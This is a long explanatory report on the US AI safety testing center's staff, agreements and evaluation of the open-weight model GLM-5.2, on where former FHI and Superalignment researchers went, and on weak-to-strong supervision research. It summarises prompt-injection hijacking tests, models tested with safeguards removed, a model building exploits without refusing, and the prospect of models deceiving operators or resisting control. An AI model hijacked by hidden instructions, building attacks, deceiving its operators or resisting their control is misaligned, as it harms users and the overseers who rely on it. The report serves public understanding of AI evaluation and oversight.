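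Others think that working closer to Trump could give the center more prominence, and perhaps more money. Its recent history gives this view some support, since White House officials ignored CAISI's tests when it worked at a distance from them. Closeness to a head of government also doesn't have to end publication. In Britain, Jade Leung advises the prime minister while helping to run the institute, which has continued to publish.

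But the White House had already used its power over CAISI, mostly to restrict it, before the informal reporting began. By the best available accounts, its officials removed Burns, took down the announcement of the company agreements and stopped the reports. The loss of independence that critics describe had therefore partly happened already. Direct reporting would make interference easier to conceal, because an official who can ask for changes to a draft has less need to forbid publication.

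The influence the center gains in return will depend partly on the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that Trump created in the autumn under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its work includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and a review of how AI companies report breaches, all of which overlap with CAISSI's work. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the group has 120 days to make recommendations, after which the administration could extend its work or transfer it to another body. CAISSI would be an obvious candidate to take over the work if it has a director by then.

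## Staff, agreements and testing capacity carried over in the US institute

The American center kept testing models while it was renamed twice and led by a succession of directors. By May 2026 its staff had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its losses are harder to count because officials have said much more about its agreements than about its staff.

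The table compares the institute just before its renaming in June 2025 with the latest evidence, mostly from July to November 2026.

| Item | Kept | Changed | Lost | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Enough specialists to run a full evaluation in July 2026 | NIST's head doubles as acting director | Several directors and an unstated number of others | Headcount at either date |
| Budget | $10 million a year | More partners and tasks for the same sum | Some purchasing power, through inflation | The share spent on testing |
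| Agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic as partners | New terms, and three more companies | Safety as the main stated purpose | Which clauses changed |
| Access to models | Tests before and after release | Support for classified tests | No known withdrawals | Whether companies share every major model |
| Work with the UK institute | Joint tests | More emphasis on security | Nothing known | What the two share privately |
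| Test methods | Earlier benchmarks and results | New tests, some of them private | Nothing known | Whether staff test for loss of control |
| Published results | Reports on Chinese models until July 2026 | A partner company released a joint test | Regular reports | What unpublished reports contain |
| Consortium | "Some of its previous work" | A turn towards innovation and adoption | "Safety" in its name | Which projects ended |

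### Staff

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo added five people to the institute's leadership in April 2024 (Cooper 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*). Adam Russell was to be chief vision officer, Mara Quintero Campbell acting chief operating officer, Rob Reich senior adviser and Mark Latonero head of international engagement. Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, became head of AI safety. His job was to oversee evaluations that addressed national security concerns, so the institute was already working on national security before Trump returned to office.

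It is unclear how many of the five remain. The center's page on NIST's website named no staff in November 2026.

In early 2025 the new administration threatened to dismiss probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a job and have less protection than other federal workers. The institute was little more than a year old, so almost everyone it had hired from outside government would have been on probation. There is no reliable count of how many left. The ABC News story of November 2026 says only that the "tiny" center "has experienced departures".

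The $10 million budget would pay for roughly 25 to 50 specialists at most, assuming that each costs $200,000 to $400,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, and that nothing is spent on computing. The actual payroll could be well below that range, but staff on loan from other agencies could make the working team larger than the payroll.

Even a few departures matter in a staff of 25 to 50. The White House planned to take over three senior officials in October 2026, or 6–12% of the staff. According to CNA, they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the center about six months earlier.

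The best evidence that technical staff stayed is indirect. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) said that the center had assembled scientists with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity, and that it had been helping American developers "for the last year". That year began under Biden, before the renaming, so NIST was presenting the work as continuous, though the same people may not have done it throughout.

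Leadership was also changing at NIST, the institute's host agency. Slides that NIST (2025) prepared for its advisory committee in June listed seven leadership changes, six of them acting appointments, and the agency also had an acting director.

Recruitment remained difficult. In July 2026 Kratsios told a House committee that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted the center to attract talented people for "tours of duty". That may be realistic, but staff on short tours take their experience with them when they leave, so the center would depend more on written procedures and reusable tests.

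### Agreements that either side can abandon

The institute signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that let it examine each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The parties also agreed to work together on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

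Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. For each new model, the company therefore has to choose to hand it over, and the government has to choose to spend staff time testing it. Neither can enforce the agreement in court if the other stops cooperating.

If each side has a 90% chance of wanting to continue in any given year, and the two decide independently, the agreement has an 81% chance of lasting one year and a 53% chance of lasting three. If only one side could end it, its chance of lasting three years would be 73%. Real decisions are less independent, since a company may keep cooperating for fear of offending the government.

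Both the companies and the government had reasons to continue the agreements under Trump. The companies got outside scrutiny and some goodwill from a government that buys AI and can restrict its export. Officials got to see what new models could do before the public did. These incentives remained after Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the policy that had prompted the agreements.

The agreements survived on new terms. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* says the center renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST did not say in its May 2026 announcement which clauses had changed. The public descriptions suggest a change of purpose. In 2024 the institute emphasized safety research, whereas in 2026 the center emphasized national security and the state of international competition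 in AI. Both descriptions include access to models before release.

Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced on 5 May 2026, brought the number of partner companies to five. The agreements cover tests before and after release, targeted research and work in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group the center convenes. Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfill it.

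Anthropic's agreement faced the hardest test because of the company's feud with the Pentagon and the export restrictions that the Commerce Department imposed in June. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, published after Fall's resignation, still listed Anthropic among the center's partners. A July report offers stronger evidence. For that report, the center tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 with some safeguards switched off, a form the public could not use. Anthropic had evidently kept giving the center special access despite the feud, although the staff may have run those tests before the June restrictions.

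An agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, also outlasted both renamings. The two sides announced it in February 2025 as a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard arrangement for joint work between federal laboratories and companies. It produced its first benchmark, DualChem, twenty months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject of the benchmark, which consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes.

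Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. On average, they answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models often recognized that a question was dual-use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one. Like the work with developers, this work continued because both sides still wanted it, but the partners also didn't need access to any company's unreleased model to build the test.

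### Money, partners and joint tests

The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. The renaming therefore came with neither a budget cut nor any of the extra money that some members of Congress wanted. But the same budget had to cover more work. In March 2026 the center and the nonprofit OpenMined began developing ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) also mentions a partnership with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, and an initiative on standards for AI agents.

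Cooperation with Britain survived the change in the center's attitude to foreign regulation. In 2025 American and British staff looked for security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. In September, NIST reported that both companies had described "concrete security improvements" resulting from the work. This is better evidence that the testing was useful than the number of evaluations, because the companies changed something. The 2024 agreements had provided for this kind of cooperation.

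The two institutes were still working together ten months later. On 23 July 2026 they published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which examined the hacking abilities of a Chinese model. The assessment included a test of whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

The industry consortium is harder to judge. Its promise to continue "some" of its previous work implies that other work would end. Its long membership list is weaker evidence of capacity than a completed test, since members can stay on the list without doing much.

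### How the center tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. The center finished evaluating it on 8 July and published the evaluation on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Officials did make an exception to the June halt, since the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese models, appeared after it.

According to CAISI's full report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the model and ran it on cloud servers they controlled, so they did not depend on Z.ai's service. They reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that they had set the model up correctly. They then compared it with American models on tests of hacking, programming, science and mathematics.

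For the hacking test ExploitBench, staff gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model had to build the most powerful attack it could from each flaw, and the score is the percentage of possible steps towards full control that it achieved. The center ran its own version of the test in Inspect, the British institute's free software. For PortBench, which the center created and keeps private, models had to rewrite programs in a different programming language. The results, in percent, include these:

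| Benchmark | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs (private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults (public test) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
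| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the center's private test it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. It trailed Opus 4.8 by about 12 points on the public programming test and 19 points on the private one. The gap may be wider on the private test partly because models can absorb the answers to public tests during training, but the two tests also measure different skills.

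To compare models over time, staff combined the results into a single scale on which 400 points represent a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was roughly level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The calculation also used results from benchmarks in the center's earlier DeepSeek evaluation, so the center was still using its older work.

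GLM-5.2's safeguards were inconsistent. It refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks that required it to build an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Staff tried 31 publicly known attacks that hijack a model through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. Attacks tailored to GLM-5.2 were more of a threat, but it appeared to withstand them longer than other open-weight models did. Because its weights are open, someone who runs it can remove its safeguards.

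In this report, the government center calls GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and more resistant to hijacking than its Chinese rivals. These findings give some reassurance, since a center instructed to assess adversaries' models might be tempted to exaggerate their faults. The capability comparison with American models needs care, though, because the center switched off those models' system-level safeguards for the tests. Their scores therefore show what they can do at their most capable, not what an ordinary customer gets.

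### Capacity without publication

The center kept the ability to test frontier models after its mandate changed, at least until July 2026. It produced the GLM-5.2 evaluation in about three weeks, which it could not have done if it had lost its specialists. In June 2025, MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted the head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That was partly a hope at the time, but the center's later work on security supports it.

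The evidence is weaker for other risks. The GLM-5.2 report covers general ability, hacking, hijacking and safeguards, but has no test of whether the model would deceive its operators or resist their control. That may reflect the new mandate's emphasis on "demonstrable risks", or just the choice of tests for this model. There is also less evidence from after July. DualChem shows that a joint project finished in October, but most of the work may have been done earlier.

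Keeping the old testing capacity may not be enough, either. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, points out that testers still have no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. If an agent books a flight, a tester who checks only the booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Testers have to read the whole record of the agent's actions, which takes longer than marking an answer right or wrong.

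Unpublished tests can still protect the public. If the center reports a flaw privately, the developer can repair it, and the developer's customers benefit without hearing about it. Officials can also use secret results in their decisions, though the dispute over Anthropic's models suggested that they might not. But outside researchers, businesses choosing a model and voters can't check the method, compare products or find out whether a developer ignored a warning.

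Suppose the center tests ten American models, finds serious flaws in three and publishes nothing. A company choosing among the ten learns only that the government has tested them all. If it picks one at random, it still has a 30% chance of choosing a model with a serious flaw, unless the developers have fixed the problems. It might be worse off than before if it assumes that the government approved every model it tested.

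Publishing reports only on Chinese models can also mislead readers, who see those models' faults in detail and may conclude that American models have fewer. The center has findings on American models but keeps them private. The GLM-5.2 report partly avoids this problem by including American models for comparison, and some of its most useful information is about them. But the center chose those comparisons to put a Chinese model in context, so they don't amount to a safety assessment of any American model.

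The Associated Press contrasts the center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The center cannot set such standards, so publication was its main way to influence anyone outside the government and the companies it tested.

Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies also evaluate themselves or hire others to do it. Part of the answer is that a company can't dismiss a government evaluator the way it can dismiss one it hired. But a company can stop sending models to the center, and outsiders might not notice while the center publishes so little.

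## Where the people went

Officials have never published a headcount for the American institute, so outsiders can't say how many of its staff left. Former members of FHI and OpenAI's Superalignment team are easier to follow because many have public careers. But the careers of a few well-known members don't show what happened to the rest, and finding that out requires a full list of each group's members.

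### How to trace a group

A tracer should choose a date and list everyone who belonged to the group on that day before looking up what any of them did next. Otherwise, people who did well are more likely to get onto the list. The tracer then records each person's post one year and two years after the group ended, and puts each post in one of four classes. "Same work" means the subject the person worked on in the group, whoever the new employer is. "Related work" covers other research or policy on AI safety and large-scale risks. The last two classes are for people who left the field and people whose posts are unknown. The unknowns stay in the total, since dropping them amounts to assuming that they did as well as the others.

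A staff list from FHI's last day would omit the governance team and everyone else who left during the hiring freeze, most of whom would be on a list from late 2019. Jan Kulveit, for example, worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, so he would be only on the 2019 list.

Archived staff pages are the obvious source of names, but they may be out of date. FHI's staff lost the ability to update their website in 2022, so a copy saved in 2023 could still list people who had left. Author lists include outsiders, such as Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who co-wrote FHI's 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. They also leave out administrators who never wrote a paper.

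### The counts

The most complete list of where people went covers the first ten to finish the Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI's *Senior Research Scholar* job description lists these as two-year posts paying £32,236 to £36,609 a year. The ten finished together, probably in autumn 2020, since the programme had started two years earlier.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight of the ten scholars. Three were staying at FHI: Cassidy Nelson as acting co-lead of the biotechnology team, Chris van Merwijk as an AI safety researcher and Max Daniel as manager of the scholars programme. Ashwin Acharya was going to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Carina Prunkl to Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI. Ozzie Gooen had a $200,000 grant to run the Quantified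 Uncertainty Research Institute. Ondrej Bajgar had the offer of a doctoral place at Oxford to study intelligent machines, and an affiliation with FHI. Xavier Tierney was about to start a master's degree in economics. The other two did not want to make their plans public.

If Tierney counts as having left, seven of the ten were staying in the field. Two others kept their plans private, so the true share was between 70% and 90%. Excluding those two would give 88%, close to the top of that range.

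Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg, Toby Ord, Eric Drexler and Lewis Hammond were probably still at FHI when it closed, though the list of its last staff is incomplete. Seven months after the closure, Ough reported on all of them except Hammond. Bostrom was promoting a book about life after superintelligence has gone well, and planned to write shorter pieces from then on. Sandberg was finishing a book on the physical limits of advanced civilizations and had joined the newly founded Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Drexler was still working on AI governance and strategy. Ord had moved to AI governance at the Oxford Martin School.

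The Superalignment team had about 27 members, counting its two leaders and the 25 or so people OpenAI reassigned. Only the leaders' later jobs are well documented.

| Group | People listed | Same work | Related work | Left the field | Unknown or untraced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research scholars finishing the programme, probably 2020 | All 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| FHI staff at the closure, April 2024 | 5, out of an unknown total | 3 | 1 | 0 | Hammond and everyone unlisted |
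| Superalignment team, May 2024 | 2, out of about 27 | 1 | 1 | 0 | About 25 |

Neither FHI count meets the one-year standard, because the institute announced the scholars' plans before they finished and Ough wrote too soon after the closure. The third row has too little data to support any percentage.

The team's December 2023 paper on controlling strong models with weaker ones lists twelve authors, including Collin Burns, Leopold Aschenbrenner and both of the team's leaders. Burns moved to Anthropic and later spent four days as director of the American institute. Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in April 2024 and later founded an investment firm. He would count as someone who left alignment research if the team's members were listed as of December 2023, but he would be missing from a list made in May 2024. A fuller trace would follow the other eight authors through the affiliations on their later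 papers.

### From Oxford to OpenAI and out again

At least five people with ties to FHI later worked at OpenAI: Jan Leike, Aschenbrenner, Miles Brundage, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe. All five had left the company by the end of October 2024. Most continued similar work elsewhere, so OpenAI lost more safety expertise than the field did.

After leaving FHI, Leike helped create the method of training models with people's ratings, which he later argued would fail with superintelligence. He joined Anthropic, which had its own frontier models, in the same month that he resigned from OpenAI, and announced that his new team would continue the Superalignment research.

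Ilya Sutskever, who had not come through FHI, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company intends to build superintelligence and sell nothing else before then. The Superalignment team was supposed to work out how to control such a system, whereas his new company also intends to create one. Careful researchers could disagree about whether this is the same work, so anyone tracing where people went should write down their rules before classifying anyone.

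Brundage led the writing of FHI's report on malicious uses of AI. At OpenAI he advised the company and headed its AGI Readiness team, and he left in October 2024 as the company disbanded the team. He later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI developers.

Leung moved from FHI's governance group to OpenAI and then to the British government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in establishing the UK institute and building its technical research. At the end of September 2026 she gave up her full-time roles as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser, for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship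 at Stanford's Hoover Institution. A tracer would class her as doing the "same work" before and after that change, even though she had given up two full-time jobs.

FHI's governance team became its own organization, and several other former members and associates of FHI also started organizations. Katja Grace, Owain Evans and others began the project that became AI Impacts, which collects experts' forecasts about AI. Stuart Armstrong cofounded a start-up that is trying to develop safe AI. Jason Matheny, once a research associate, founded the Georgetown center that later hired Acharya.

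FHI contributed more to some of these organizations than to others. Peter Taylor, another associate, started the Lighthill Risk Network, which brings scientific advice to insurers. According to FHI's old alumni page, he had worked in the Lloyd's insurance market for 25 years, so he probably had most of the contacts he needed before he met anyone at FHI.

### What they could take with them

People keep their skills, and often their collaborators, when they change jobs. Prunkl left the scholars programme in 2020, and Leike had left FHI years before that. Both co-wrote a 2021 paper on ethics in AI research with Allan Dafoe, who led the governance team. Sandberg lists the paper among FHI's contributions.

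Researchers who leave lose access to their employer's chips, unreleased models and internal data. A few days after the Superalignment team ended, Salib (2024) wrote in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher worried about safety, with the best models to study, talented colleagues and immense resources. He argued that people who gave this up must have concluded that the company had abandoned its commitment to safety.

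Leike lost less by resigning than Salib assumed, because he soon had access to Anthropic's models in place of OpenAI's. The argument is stronger for anyone who left for a university or a small nonprofit, where researchers usually have to study models that developers have already released. Salib also named O'Keefe and Daniel Kokotajlo as recent departures, but both worked on AI governance, where access to the newest model matters less than in technical research.

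People who leave a post lose the authority that came with it. Leike had no claim on the computing power OpenAI had promised once he left, and a former director of a government institute can no longer sign agreements on its behalf.

A team's habit of working together is harder to see in a career table. Suppose a team of 25 breaks up, with ten members staying at the company, ten joining the same rival and five going to five different employers. If all 25 still worked on AI safety, a tracer would report that everyone had persisted. But only 90 of the team's 300 possible pairs of colleagues would still share an employer, 45 at each company. By that measure, 70% of the working relationships would have been broken or at least become harder to maintain.

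The calculation exaggerates the loss, because many of the 300 pairs would never have worked closely together. Some people also keep collaborating across employers, as Prunkl and Leike did. But employees of rival developers have less freedom to do this than academics who move between universities, because they can't share unreleased models or confidential results.

### When the new employer is a developer

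An independent researcher who joins an AI developer can experiment on the newest models and may be able to change how the company trains them. But the company's managers decide which projects get computing power and which results are published. FHI's researchers had to influence developers from outside, and sometimes they did. According to Ough, Owain Evans and two research scholars helped create a test of AI truthfulness that major developers were still using in 2024.

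The researcher's personal interests change too. Someone who holds shares in a developer gains when its products sell, and risks money as well as a job by criticizing it. OpenAI's exit agreement made that risk unusually explicit until 2024. FHI's staff had short contracts and a difficult host university, but they could criticize any AI company without endangering their pay.

Safety research can also help a company sell its products. Salib notes that the training method Leike helped invent is credited with making language models useful for chat. The method made models better at following instructions, but it also helped create the commercial race that many safety researchers fear. Salib adds that Leike and Sutskever could easily have found prestigious work making AI more capable. Job titles such as "research scientist" don't show whether someone works on safety or capabilities, so anyone who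 traces a former safety researcher to a developer has to check what that person works on. Otherwise the count will include people who now use their expertise for something other than safety.

Ties to a developer can also limit a person's opportunities in government, as Burns apparently found in Washington. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement lists leading AI labs, government agencies, nonprofits and academic centres among the places now working on its topics. People in all of them can study the same questions, but a lab employee isn't as free as an academic to state their conclusions in public. Anyone tracing where people went should therefore record the type of employer as well as the type of work.

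### Would they have done it anyway?

In the same statement, the institute predicted that its alumni would keep researching its questions in Oxford and elsewhere. The careers of Leike, Brundage and Leung support this, but all three became well known partly because they stayed in a field that grew very quickly.

FHI's old alumni page, which dates from about 2013, partly corrects for this bias because it includes people with less prominent careers. It lists four former research fellows whose later careers Ough's retrospective doesn't cover. All four stayed in universities. Rebecca Roache, who had studied the ethics of human enhancement, moved to the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics. Rafaela Hillerbrand, who had worked on catastrophic risks, led a group on the ethics of energy technology in Aachen and then moved to Delft. Eric Mandelbaum went to Yale and Nicholas Shackel to Cardiff, both apparently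 to work on more general philosophy. On a generous reading, two of the four stayed close to FHI's subjects.

Even a complete list couldn't show how many people would have entered the field without FHI. The institute's recruitment suggests that the answer differed by post. According to its *Open Positions at FHI*, full-time research jobs were for people already doing research that suited the institute. Many of them would presumably have continued elsewhere. The scholars programme was more likely to change what people did, because it was for those who had not yet started a doctorate and for postdoctoral researchers who wanted to switch fields. But the programme was highly selective, so its members probably had other good options. Bajgar's doctorate, for example, was funded by a British research council and DeepMind and did not depend on FHI's money.

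The fairest comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed a place, because they were nearly as strong and the main difference is that they never joined. If 70% of the scholars and 50% of these applicants were in the field five years later, the programme would seem to have raised the share who stayed by 20 percentage points.

Ten people in each group would be far too few to establish this, because chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 21 points, which is more than the effect itself. With 100 in each group, the typical error would fall to about 7 points, but FHI never had that many scholars. A convincing estimate would require pooling data from several programmes, whose administrators would have to release records of the people they turned away.

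Whether people stay in the field also depends on who is hiring. The early fellows left FHI when few employers wanted specialists in AI safety or catastrophic risk. By 2020 the departing scholars could choose among new research centres, and in 2024 Leike could move to a rival developer within weeks. People stayed at high rates after 2020 partly because other institutions were hiring, and those rates would probably fall if several of these institutions closed or lost their funding at the same time. Three of the ten scholars went next to FHI, which a few months later could no longer recruit.

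## Which research continued

An institution's ideas can outlast it if people keep reading them, even though its researchers have to find new employers. In the summer of 2026, more than two years after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, researchers were still publishing extensions of the team's best-known paper. FHI's ideas have lasted too, although several of the most famous are older than the institute.

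### Extension, use and adoption

An idea can outlast its institution in three ways. Other researchers may extend it, which means changing it, checking it or finding its limits rather than just mentioning it. Practitioners may use it, for instance when they decide whether to publish a dangerous finding. Or a government or company may adopt it by writing it into a law, a mandate or a safety policy. Any of these can happen without the others, as when researchers spend years extending a method that no developer trusts, or a minister borrows a phrase without the reasoning behind it.

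Citation counts are a poor substitute for these tests because they count a reference that misdescribes an idea the same as a careful replication. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) cites weak-to-strong generalization, the Superalignment team's main idea, but describes it as a weaker learner improving with imperfect supervision from a stronger source. This is nearly the reverse of the original idea, in which a strong model learns from a weak one.

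Citation counts also grow with the field, which can hide a decline in interest. If 10% of 100 papers cite an idea one year, 5% of 200 the next year and 2.5% of 400 the year after, the count stays at ten while the share of papers citing the idea falls by three-quarters. Counts can also understate an idea's influence once it becomes ordinary vocabulary, because people who write "existential risk" rarely cite the paper that defined it.

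### What FHI originated and what it spread

In his footnotes, Sandberg traces existential risk, astronomical waste and differential technological development to papers that Bostrom published in 2002 and 2003, before FHI existed. Yet he lists all three among the many basic concepts "originally invented at FHI" that he says are now almost commonplace in discussions of humanity's future. FHI's contribution was to pay people to develop these ideas and explain them to others.

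| Idea | First set out | FHI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | I. J. Good, 1965 | Spread it, mainly through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) |
| Existential risk | Bostrom, 2002 | Developed and publicized it |
| Information hazards | Bostrom, 2011 | Originated it |
| Unilateralist's curse | Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg, 2016 | Originated it |
| AI governance as a field | Programme of 2017, research agenda of 2018 | Gave it a name, a plan and a home, by Sandberg's account |
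| Structured transparency | Andrew Trask and colleagues, 2020 | Originated it jointly with outsiders |

Good, a British mathematician, argued that if a machine were cleverer than any person, it could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom's bestseller on the subject began as one chapter of a planned book on existential risk. In 2026, the UK institute's directors warned the prime minister about self-improving AI, a danger that Good had foreseen and FHI had publicized.

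An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. Researchers are still extending the idea. Ord's framework for comparing humanity's possible long-run futures, which Sandberg counts among FHI's work, appeared in Oxford University Press's collection *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. Officials showed the clearest interest before FHI closed, when Ord wrote for the UN's 2020 Human Development Report and a British prime minister quoted his book *The Precipice* to the UN General Assembly. The 2026 letter is about losing control of AI, which could cause an existential catastrophe, but officials can worry about losing control without accepting Bostrom's broader category of existential risk.

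An information hazard is true information that could cause harm. FHI's staff applied the concept to biotechnology in 2019 and helped other organizations with their policies, so practitioners were already using it before the institute closed. AI developers now face a similar problem when a model answers questions about chemistry, and Scale AI's DualChem benchmark tests how models handle such questions. But people kept dangerous knowledge secret long before Bostrom's 2011 paper on information hazards, so DualChem doesn't necessarily derive from it.

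The unilateralist's curse arises when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose ten laboratories could each release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If release required six of the ten to agree, the chance of a mistake would be about three in a million. Real laboratories share some assumptions, so their errors are less independent than this.

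The argument applies directly to open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, because other developers can't reverse one company's decision to release. It is therefore more relevant in 2026 than when it was published, though that isn't evidence that anyone consults it before a release.

AI governance is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies can direct the development and use of AI. FHI's programme survives as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the field now includes think tanks and research institutes around the world. Governments have also taken up some of the field's subjects. FHI's 2018 report on malicious uses of AI covered an area where the UK institute now has a team. But officials would have had to deal with criminals using AI even if no one at Oxford had written about it.

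The history of structured transparency is easier to trace. The term means using technology to let people learn what they need from data without seeing the rest. Trask led the 2020 paper on the subject, and his co-authors included Allan Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel of FHI's governance team. He had earlier founded OpenMined, the American institute's partner in developing confidential evaluations. An idea that FHI helped develop has therefore reached a government project, although Trask's organization might well have worked on that project without the paper.

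### How a weak model can teach a strong one

The Superalignment team's main idea has a much fuller record. It addresses the problem OpenAI created the team to solve, which is that people can't reliably judge the work of an AI much cleverer than themselves, such as a million lines of complicated code. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem before superhuman models existed by using a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

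The researchers first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers and treated its score as the ceiling, the best the large model could do.

The student might simply learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. But a large model has already learned a great deal from the text it was first trained on, and it may need the labels only to identify the task. A student that understands what the teacher is trying to do can then do it better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalization, and measured it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

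PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak model scores 60, the student 78 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered 18 of 30 points, and the PGR is 0.6. A student that copied the weak model perfectly would get 0, and one that did worse than the weak model would get a negative PGR. The measure becomes unreliable when the weak score is close to the ceiling. With a weak score of 88 and a ceiling of 90, a one-point change in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

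### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The student models almost always outperformed their teachers, but the margins varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence |
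| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Teaching through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on relevant text without labels |

The confidence method rewards the student for being sure of its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and largest student, it raised the typical PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than simple training when the two models were closer in size, and no method worked in every setting.

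The weak result on predicting people's preferences matters most, because developers rely on such predictions to align their models. It suggested that existing training methods would fail with superhuman AI unless improved. On this task, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first, then got worse as they began to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers, which a human supervising a superhuman model would not have.

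Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons why the real problem could be harder than their experiment. A future model may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's, because it will have learned a lot about how people think. Superhuman knowledge might also be harder to draw out, because no human text demonstrates it, while the large models in the experiment had learned from text by people who could do the test tasks well.

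### Replications and failures

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the experiment with two openly available models. A teacher with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) supervised a student with 8 billion. Four of the 25 sets of language questions were uninformative because every model got almost every question right. The student beat its teacher on the other 21.

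EleutherAI had much less success improving the result. Its researchers retrained the student on its own improved labels, changed how they penalized errors and removed suspicious examples, mostly without consistent benefit. The confidence method did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the 2023 paper, in which the method helped little at such sizes.

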